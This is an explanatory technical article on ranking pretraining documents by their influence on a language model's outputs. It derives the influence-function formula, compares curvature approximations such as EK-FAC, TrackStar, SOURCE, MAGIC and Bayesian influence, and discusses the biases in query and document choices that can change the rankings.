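# Ranking Pretraining Documents with Influence Functions, and the Biases of Such Rankings

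## What it means to attribute a model's behaviour to its training documents

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. For language models, the examples are mostly documents from the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text a model first learns from, and the result is usually a list of these documents ranked by estimated effect. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can produce such a list without retraining the model. Researchers use the lists to debug wrong answers and curate training data, and some hope they will help settle who deserves payment for the text a model learned from.

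Take a model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Which web pages led it to do so? An attribution run starts from the prompt and the completion, gives every candidate document a number, and returns the documents with the highest numbers first. One might expect encyclopedia articles about Poland at the top. Real lists are often odder than that. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a method called TrackStar over all 365 million passages of C4, a public collection of English web text, for a model with 8 billion parameters. These are some of the documents that came out on top:

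| Prompt | Completion | Rank | Document | States the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of | Addis Ababa | 1 | Biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California | No |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of | Addis Ababa | 2 | A reader's thanks for a post about the song "Addis Ababa Bete" by Alemayehu Eshete | No |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language | Dutch | 1 | Family-history entry that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam | No, though it makes the answer likely |
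| Victoria Park is located in the following country | United Kingdom | 1 | Description of Victoria Park in east London | Yes |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of | Detroit | 1 | Notes for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia | No |

Chang and colleagues regard the podcast as noise. The two Ethiopian pages are harder to judge because they contain the first name of the man in the prompt. The model may have learned nothing about him and predicted the city from his name, in which case the answer did come from pages like these. We can't tell from the list alone whether that happened or the method erred.

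### Terms

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting them. The model works through the corpus token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability was high and large when it was low. The gradient for a document is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on that document. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, a batch of documents at a time. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

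A document is whatever unit the corpus stores, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code, though some studies score shorter passages or single sentences. A query is the prompt and completion, or other measured behaviour, whose origins someone wants to find. The influence score is the estimated effect of one document on one query. Papers use different sign conventions, but here a positive score means the document makes the queried output more likely. Many papers call documents with high positive scores "proponents".

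### What a pretraining corpus contains

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full data behind its open Olmo models, which makes them a convenient example. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists both the pool of cleaned text and the mix that the developers drew from it for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix | Documents in mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 3.15 billion |
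| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 83.8 million |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 526 million |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 95.5 million |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 9.10 million |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 4.24 million |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 3.87 billion |

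The sources differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and their ranking by size depends on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens but only about 2% of the documents, because they are long. Code makes up 6.9% of the tokens and nearly 14% of the documents. Comparing sources per document therefore favours some of them.

Developers remove most duplicates before training. Olmo 3's developers had 38.7 billion web documents before this step. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated stretches of text inside documents and reduced the count to 9.7 billion. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) de-duplicated most of its datasets but left small ones of confirmed high quality as they were. A corpus with a reputation for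 cleanliness may still contain many repeats. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) took a sample of Common Corpus, whose makers report negligible duplication, and kept only the first occurrence of each sentence, which reduced the sample from 341 million sentences to 163 million.

After removing repeated text, developers deliberately put some of it back. In the table above, code and both mathematical sources have more text and more documents in the mix than in the pool, so the mix must include repeats. The Olmo 3 developers chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixes and fitting a formula to the results, with a ceiling of roughly four to seven repetitions for any one domain. *Olmo 3* also notes that text copied by many websites tends to be slightly better, which is a reason to favour it. The developers of another open model, *K2-V2* (2025),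 applied that idea by giving a weight of 3 to web documents with a handful of duplicates and 10 to those with more than a thousand.

Each time the model trains on a document is an exposure. The number of exposures varies between documents for the reasons just given, and can also vary between models trained on the same mix. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller models of the previous Olmo generation made one pass over their corpus, the 13-billion-parameter model made 1.2 passes, and the 32-billion-parameter model made 1.5.

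### The leave-one-out effect

The natural way to define a document's contribution is to imagine training without it. Write θ for the parameters after training on the whole corpus, and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except document z. For a query q, the leave-one-out effect of z is

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ)

where L is the loss on the query. If the loss is higher when z is missing, then z supported the output and the effect is positive.

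Nobody can measure this for every document in a pretraining corpus, because each document would need its own training run. The main pretraining phase of the largest Olmo 3 model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, which comes to about $2 million at the developers' price of $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating that run for each of 3.87 billion documents would cost more than $7 quadrillion and, if the runs were done one after another, take about 470 million years.

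Retraining a model without a document is also a noisy way to measure that document's influence. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models if the random starting values or the order of the documents differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the random seed alone can change a training example's influence significantly. One document among billions should have a very small effect on most queries, so to detect it above the noise, one would have to repeat the runs with and without the document many times and compare averages.

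Duplicates raise a different problem, which more computing power would not solve. If five copies of a page say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a model trained without one of them can still learn the fact from the other four. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even if the model learned the fact only from those copies. Researchers have to decide whether "leaving out the document" means removing one copy or all of them, and the choice can change a ranking.

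Influence functions avoid the retraining. They use gradients and the shape of the loss around one trained model to estimate how the model's behaviour would change if a document counted slightly more or less in training.

### History

Statisticians studied the influence of single data points long before language models existed, beginning with outliers in linear regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook case in which the data lie along the line y = 2x except for one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2, which rotates the fitted line by almost 90 degrees. One way to find such points is to refit the model once for each data point, leaving that point out. Even for regression, this took enough computation that statisticians looked for shortcuts. In 1974 Frank Hampel proposed the influence function, which describes how an estimate changes when one data point receives a little more weight.

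Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017 and used them, among other things, to find mislabelled and poisoned training examples. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe two later challenges to the method. Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with actual retraining and generally found no strong correlation. Bae and colleagues later argued that the scores approximate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

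Scale was the other obstacle. Until 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. That year, the AI company Anthropic and academic researchers applied them to a model with 52 billion. Anthropic reported in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but that the influence of any single sequence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. The study searched only a small part of the pretraining corpus. A year later, Chang and colleagues used a smaller model and searched their whole corpus, storing 87 terabytes of compressed gradients to do so.

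### Three questions that one ranking has to answer

People read a ranked list of documents as the answer to at least three different questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Finding the documents that contain an answer can be done from the texts alone, without the model, and a search engine may do it better than an influence function. Chang and colleagues compared the influence method TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, on 5,415 factual queries. They scored each ranking by the position of the first passage that stated the fact, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. However, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites benchmarks on which gradient-based methods beat BM25.

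The effect of adding or removing one document depends on the model and on the rest of its training data. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one further step on a top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Passages from TrackStar raised it by 2.11% on average and passages from BM25 by 0.83%, even though TrackStar was worse at finding passages that contained the fact. This test does not directly measure the leave-one-out effect, because it adds a passage at the very end of training, while the leave-one-out effect is defined by removing one from the start.

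**What did a whole source contribute?** A newspaper that wants payment, or a developer deciding whether to license a dataset, cares more about the whole source than about single pages. *Capabilibara* (2026) tried to measure contributions at this larger scale by scoring 5.68 million documents from the Olmo 3 data and sorting them into 576 groups by topic and format. It concluded that a model's social reasoning depends strongly on informal discussion, personal essays and question-and-answer pages. However, adding up the scores of single documents can underestimate their joint effect. Removing any one of the five pages about Warsaw has almost no effect, yet removing all five could make the model lose the fact. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

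*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how well it guides decisions about what to train on next. But its conclusion warns that the documents that mattered most in earlier training are not necessarily the best choice for further training. For example, a model that learned a fact from a page early on may have nothing more to learn from that page.

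### The steps of a run

1. **Choose the queries.** Chang and colleagues began with 1.2 million facts and kept 5,415. They balanced the sample between rare and common facts, thinned out answers that came up too often, such as "English", and limited the number of facts that every model got wrong. A different selection could give a different picture of which documents matter.

2. **Choose the documents.** Scoring the whole corpus is rarely affordable, so most runs use a sample. For their factual queries, Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences at random and then added the sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact in question, which a purely random sample would mostly have missed.

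3. **Score every document against every query.** Software now packages this step. According to Bergson's *Trackstar* documentation, a single command in that library estimates the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends in each direction) for the training documents and for the queries, mixes the two estimates, computes the query gradients and scores the training set. The expense remains: the scoring behind *Capabilibara* took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.

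4. **Combine the scores.** To say anything about a source, one has to turn millions of numbers into one. The sum, the average and the source's share of the top-ranked documents are all in use, and they can put the same sources in different orders.

5. **Check the result against training.** The cheapest check is the extra training step that Chang and colleagues used. Sindlinger and colleagues went further and trained a second model from scratch on a corpus from which they had filtered the sentences supporting the facts they meant to test. They then judged the rankings only on facts that the first model had learned and the second had not.

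## Computing the influence of one document

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect in two steps. It first estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the document's weight changed slightly, then how much that shift would change the loss on the query. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

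### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N documents in the corpus. Now give one document z some extra weight by adding its loss again, multiplied by a small number ε. Training would then minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The document counts twice when ε = 1/N and is removed from the corpus when ε = −1/N. The parameters that minimize the loss depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε).

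At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means that

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

for every small ε. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, which rearranges to

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss J, with one row and one column for each parameter. It describes how sharply J curves in each direction. Multiplying the document gradient ∇L(z, θ) by the inverse H⁻¹ converts it into a change in the parameters. The minus sign is needed because extra weight on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z.

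The last step carries this shift to the query. A small change in the parameters alters the query loss by the query gradient multiplied by the change. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, so the two minus signs cancel:

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The left side is the leave-one-out effect. On the right, the small T turns the query gradient from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number. The factor 1/N is the same for every document and cannot change their order, so rankings leave it out:

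influence score of z on q = ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

As before, a positive score means that z makes the queried output more likely. Other papers use the same mathematics but the opposite sign. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, Koh and Liang reported the change in query loss when a document is given more weight, which is negative for a helpful document. Grosse and colleagues' formula also has a minus sign, but it measures the log-probability of the completion, which is minus the loss, so their scores have the same sign as the ones here. Anyone combining scores from two tools should first check which sign convention each tool uses.

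The order of multiplication matters for the cost. The product H⁻¹∇L(q, θ) does not depend on the document, so a program can compute it once per query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each document in turn. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.)

### An example with two parameters

Take a model with only two parameters. The training loss bends sharply along the first, with a curvature of 4, and gently along the second, with a curvature of 0.25. The query gradient is (1, 1), so the query is equally sensitive to both. Document A pushes hard on the first parameter and document B pushes weakly on the second:

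| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | With curvature correction | With damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 2 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 | 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.4 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, but the influence formula ranks B first. Moving the first parameter would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, so A's strong push shifts it only a little. Moving the second would raise that loss more slowly, so B's weak push shifts it four times as far as A shifts the first.

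Dividing by the curvature causes trouble in directions where the curvature is close to zero. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so a little noise in that direction could decide the score. Damping limits this by adding a constant, λ, to every curvature before the division. Documents A and B tie when λ = 1, with B ranked first at any smaller value and A at any larger one. When λ is very large, the differences in curvature hardly matter and the ranking becomes that of the plain dot product. A ranking can therefore depend on a constant chosen mainly to keep the computation stable.

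### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, which would fill 256 exabytes at four bytes each. Earlier work avoided constructing the matrix by using an algorithm called LiSSA, which starts from the query gradient and repeatedly improves an estimate of H⁻¹∇L(q, θ). Each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of rounds.

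Recent methods usually start by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. With the usual language-model loss, this matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. It can also be estimated from gradients alone, by sampling next tokens from the model's own predictions, computing the gradient for each sampled token, and measuring how the entries of these gradients vary together. The full estimate is far too large to store, and the methods below differ in which parts they keep.

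**Gradient similarity** ignores the curvature by treating it as 1 in every direction. This leaves the plain dot product of the two gradients, as in the first column of scores above. TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up the dot products from several checkpoints, while a common variant uses only the last one to save compute. A high score means that training on the document and training on the query would move the same parameters in the same direction. The score doesn't account for how much that movement would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

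**K-FAC** (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes two simplifications. First, it ignores links between different layers, so each layer has its own, smaller curvature matrix. Second, it assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights to produce its outputs, so for a single token, the gradient of the weight connecting an input to an output is the input's value times the gradient at the output. With the independence assumption, K-FAC needs only two matrices for each layer, one for how the inputs vary together and another for how the output gradients do.

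The two K-FAC matrices are much smaller than the full curvature matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, as in the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues, has 67 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. The K-FAC matrices have 285 million entries in total, and a program can invert them separately.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) reduces the error introduced by the independence assumption. The two K-FAC matrices define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space, and K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of two numbers, one from each matrix. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients. To correct a query gradient, it rewrites the gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by the measured curvature plus the damping, and converts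 the result back. This is the calculation in the two-parameter example, repeated for millions of directions. EK-FAC still ignores any curvature that links one direction to another. For the layer described above, it stores 5.25 numbers per weight.

A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, which complicates the curvature calculation. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if their gradients were unrelated, and with the square of that number if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues build the two matrices as if the tokens were independent, then use the true summed gradients to measure the curvature along each direction. They also restrict the calculation to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Their scores therefore omit any influence that passes through the attention layers, where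 tokens exchange information.

In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) combines the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. According to *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), ASTRA uses EK-FAC to reduce how many iterations its solver needs. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because the eigenvalue correction takes another pass over the data and did not clearly improve their results.

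With EK-FAC, correcting the query gradient takes little compute, and most of the work is computing the document gradients. These are too large to store, so each new set of queries requires computing them again, and doing this for the whole corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore process many queries together. They compress the corrected query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each document gradient with all of them before discarding it.

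**TrackStar** compresses the document gradients instead, so that it can compute them once and keep them. Chang and colleagues define it in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, summed over all tokens of a document or over the completion tokens of a query. This covers every parameter except the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.
2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is an estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, already keeps these estimates during training. Since both gradients receive this correction, their dot product divides each parameter's contribution by V, which acts as a rough curvature for one parameter at a time.
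3. Compress the result with random matrices. TrackStar groups the layers into eight blocks, separates attention from the other weights in each, and reduces each of the 16 parts to 4,096 numbers. A gradient with about 8 billion entries becomes a list of 65,536.
4. Correct for the curvature that remains. TrackStar records how the compressed gradients vary together, once for the training documents and once for the queries, and mixes the two records into a matrix R. It multiplies each gradient by R^(−1/2), so that the dot product of two gradients contains R⁻¹.
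5. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that the dot product measures only the angle between them.

The optimiser correction comes before the compression so that it can scale down the unusually large gradients of individual parameters. The queries are mixed into R because questions that share a template, such as "X was formed in the city of", have much of their gradients in common, and documents that match the template would otherwise fill the top of every list. For the search of C4, Chang and colleagues gave the queries' record a weight of 0.99, chosen to suppress about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. Because of this mixing, a document's TrackStar score for a query also depends on which other queries are in the set.

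Because of the scaling to length 1, a TrackStar score does not estimate how much the loss would change. In the two-parameter example, TrackStar would score A at 0.24 and B at 0.97, using the true curvatures for R and skipping steps 2 and 3. If A's gradient were twice as long, its influence score would double but its TrackStar score would stay the same. The scaling also has side effects that matter when comparing documents of different kinds.

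TrackStar also builds R from the gradients of the actual text, whereas EK-FAC uses tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Using the actual text saves computation, but Grosse and colleagues caution that the resulting matrix, called the empirical Fisher, has less favourable properties.

| Method | Curvature it keeps | What it discards | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | All differences in curvature | Dot products, if the gradients are stored |
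| K-FAC | Two matrices per layer | Links between layers, and between a layer's inputs and output gradients | New document gradients, unless a compressed version is stored |
| EK-FAC | The directions from K-FAC, with measured curvature along each | Links between layers and between directions | The same as K-FAC |
| TrackStar | An average squared gradient per parameter, then a matrix for each compressed block | Links between blocks, detail lost in compression, gradient length | Dot products with the stored gradients |

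Storage limits how much detail methods like TrackStar can keep. Li and colleagues found that reading gradients from disk took about 96% of the query time in LoGRA, a similar method. Their method, LoRIF, arranges each compressed gradient as a matrix and stores only a column and a row whose product approximates it. The space saved let them compress the gradients less in the earlier step, which improved the scores more than storing each compressed gradient exactly did. LoRIF needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, and they ran it on a model with 70 billion parameters, though with only 3.8 million training examples.

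### Where the assumptions fail

Even an exact Hessian would not make the formula exact for a language model. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* analyses five assumptions that are problematic for modern networks. For pretraining, the derivation fails at its first step, which sets the gradient to zero by assuming that training has reached a minimum. Developers normally stop before that, because further training costs money or because the model would start to overfit. When they stop, the gradient of the average loss is not zero, so the equation that the derivation differentiates does not hold.

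The formula also requires positive curvature in every direction. A large network has many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss, and there the formula divides by zero. In other directions the curvature is negative. If the second curvature in the example were −0.25, document B would score −2, and the most helpful document would appear to be the most harmful. The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping prevent both failures, but they also change what the score measures.

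A further assumption is that the final checkpoint contains all the information needed to measure a document's influence. The formula ignores when the model saw the document, how large the training steps were at the time, and what came afterwards. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, the pages that taught it may have almost no gradient by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. When they ranked documents by influence on their model's prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is in Germany, the top document was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

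### The question that damped influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure from the theory contributes to the gap between influence scores and actual retraining. They split the gap into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters. Retraining from random starting values can end at a different, equally good solution.
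- **Proximity.** Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to penalising the parameters for moving away from their trained values.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, running it again without the document also shows the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from an infinitely small change in weight to the removal of the whole document.
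- **Solver error.** The program only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every network they tried. Bae and colleagues argue that these three arise because the damped formula and leave-one-out measure different quantities, and that only the last two are errors. They named the quantity that the formula does measure the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is defined by starting from the finished model and finding new parameters that do worse on document z, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the parameters. The trained parameters are the exact solution when z has its normal weight, even if training stopped early, so the derivation works again. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the result that damped Gauss–Newton influence is the exact influence for the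 PBRF but only an approximation for leave-one-out.

To test this, Bae and colleagues removed training examples one at a time and compared the change in test loss that the influence function predicted with the change they observed. These are the correlations for networks that recognise handwritten digits, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
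|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures for retraining are noisy, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Their only language model was a two-layer network trained on a small text collection. Its largest source of disagreement was non-convergence, which also affects any pretrained model whose developers stopped training early.

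For some purposes the substitute question is good enough. A mislabelled example stands out under the PBRF too, and Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need exact retraining. They even argue that when a model has not converged, influence functions are more useful than retraining, because retraining mixes in the unwanted effect of extra training. Their argument is weaker when the question is what a newspaper contributed to a model, since that question concerns a model trained without the newspaper. The PBRF keeps predictions close to the finished model's, so it largely preserves whatever the model built on what it learned from the newspaper. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF and acknowledge that this leaves open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations, such as a network forming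 a new internal mechanism.

In the 2022 experiments, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the scores more accurately estimated a quantity that was further from the effect of retraining. The linearisation error rose sharply when the researchers removed a larger share of the data, so adding up scores to judge a whole source may be unreliable.

### Following the training run

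One way to address these problems is to trace the document's effect through training itself, without relying on a minimum. If the model trains on z at step k, the update shifts the parameters by the learning rate (the size of a training step) times the document's gradient. Each later step multiplies that shift, in each direction, by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the curvatures from the example, ten further steps leave 0.6% of the shift in the steep direction and 78% in the shallow one. Steep directions are those that matter to many other documents, so later training removes most of the document's effect there.

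Researchers call this calculation unrolling. It accounts for when the document appeared in training, which optimiser the developers used and how long they trained. But an exact version has to store the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had applied it to by then had 300,000 parameters.

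Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Where the influence formula divides by the curvature σ, SOURCE multiplies by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps in the segment. In steep directions this is almost 1/σ, as in the undamped formula. In flat directions it levels off at ηK, because a limited number of steps can move the parameters only so far. The curve is close to that of 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which gives damping a meaning: it stands for the finite length of training. In the two-parameter example with ηK = 1, SOURCE gives A 0.49 and B 0.44, close to the tie that damping of 1 produced. If more segments follow, SOURCE also shrinks the effect in each direction to allow for what the later training overwrote.

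SOURCE can therefore handle a model trained in two stages on different data, where the influence formula would have to assume that the final parameters are optimal for both. Bae and colleagues tested this by retraining networks on random subsets of their data and checking whether the summed scores predicted the results. SOURCE predicted them better than the other methods did on most tasks. Its advantage was clearest for two-stage training and for networks stopped after three passes over the data, where EK-FAC influence did worse than TracIn. Every method was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. The largest network tested had 120 million parameters.

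SOURCE requires intermediate checkpoints, which many developers do not release, and a separate EK-FAC calculation for each one. With the six checkpoints used in these experiments, it takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces the factor to the number of segments, here three.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the effect exactly. It fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the data, so that training gives one definite output for each choice of document weights. It then differentiates that output with respect to all the document weights at once, through every training step. Fixing these conditions also removes the noise between training runs, because the method measures how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Finding the average effect over many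 possible runs requires repeating the calculation with other random seeds.

MAGIC avoids storing every training step by working backwards from saved checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026) explains that MAGIC recovers the model at a given step by loading the most recent checkpoint before that step and repeating the training from there. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. These are by far the best figures for any method in this section, though removing a random 1% of a fine-tuning set is a milder change than removing a whole source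 from pretraining.

MAGIC only works if training responds smoothly to the document weights, so that doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique for models of up to 2 billion parameters, had to modify the recipes first. MAGIC is therefore better suited to a training run planned with attribution in mind than to an existing model.

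Each query also needs its own forward and backward pass through all of training. One training run of the largest Olmo 3 model costs about $2 million, so the 5,415 factual queries of Chang and colleagues would cost more than $10 billion. For this reason, Sindlinger and colleagues left both SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison. The cost is more manageable for a single query, which can be an average loss over a thousand prompts. *GUILD*, for instance, uses MAGIC to find which recorded demonstrations would improve a single evaluation score. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method to recover the results for many queries at once.

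### Bayesian influence functions

Another way to avoid inverting the Hessian is to look at many models close to the trained one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the trained parameters and take small training steps with added random noise and an extra term that pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. At regular intervals, they record the loss on every document and every query. A document's score for a query is the covariance of the two losses across these models. Under the sign convention used here, the score is positive if the models that do worse on the document also tend to do worse on the query.

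The noise moves the parameters much further in flat directions than in steep ones, so their variances depend on the curvature. In the two-parameter example, the variances would be 1/4 and 4, and the covariances with the query loss would be 0.5 for A and 2 for B, the same as the influence scores. A pull of strength 1 back towards the trained values would make both covariances 0.4, as damping did to the scores. For real networks, Kreer and colleagues show that the damped influence function is the first term of their score, which also includes more complicated effects.

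The method works with any layer, including the attention layers that EK-FAC scores usually omit. It can also score every pair of tokens in the same run. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". In retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues found the method as accurate as the best influence-function approximations. They also point out that more samples improve their estimate, whereas more data can't remove the error introduced by K-FAC's independence assumption.

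However, every sampled model has to process all the documents and all the queries. Kreer and colleagues recommend the method for small sets of queries or for scoring individual tokens, and EK-FAC for large runs in which many queries can reuse the same fitted curvature. Sampling properly around a large network is difficult, and nobody yet has a principled way to choose the strength of the pull or the amount of noise, although the scores were stable over a wide range of settings. In their 2026 conference slides, Kreer and colleagues give the current limits as about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has more than 100,000 times as many tokens.

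## Choosing the queries, the documents and the normalisation

Most of the methods described so far compare a query gradient with document gradients. Someone who wants a ranking still has to decide what the query measures, which checkpoint to take the gradients from, which documents to score, and whether to adjust for their length. Each decision can change the ranking even when the model and its training data stay the same.

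### What the query measures

The simplest query is the loss on a fixed completion, usually the correct answer. To debug a mistake, the query can use the model's own answer instead. Chang and colleagues did this for 1,592 questions that their 8-billion-parameter model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were valid alternatives. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor".

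A long completion contains more than the behaviour of interest. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used whole worked solutions to maths problems as completions. Documents tended to get similar scores for different problems of the same type, but some of this similarity seemed to come from how the model formatted its steps.

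One can also replace the loss with another function of the model's output. Chang and colleagues tried the logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) and the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which an earlier method called TRAK uses. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and, as before, averaged the reciprocal rank of the first sentence that stated the fact. The average was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with the log-odds and 0.288 with the logit, so the choice hardly matters if the calculation is done correctly. The log-odds gradient must be multiplied by 1 − p to convert it into an effect on the loss. TRAK applies an average of this factor to the whole document instead of token by token. In a separate comparison, that shortcut reduced the average reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001.

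A document can make the right answer more likely without containing anything specific to it. A page about Polish football might raise the probability of every Polish city after "The capital of Poland is". To remove this shared part, one can use the loss on "Warsaw" minus the loss on "Kraków" as the query. Gradients subtract, so

score of z on the contrast = score of z on "Warsaw" − score of z on "Kraków"

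The football page supports both answers and ends up near zero, while a page that calls Warsaw the capital keeps a high score. The ranking now depends on the choice of wrong answer. With "Paris" instead of "Kraków", the football page would rise again. The equation does not hold for TrackStar, which scales each query gradient to length 1, so one has to subtract the gradients first and then scale the difference.

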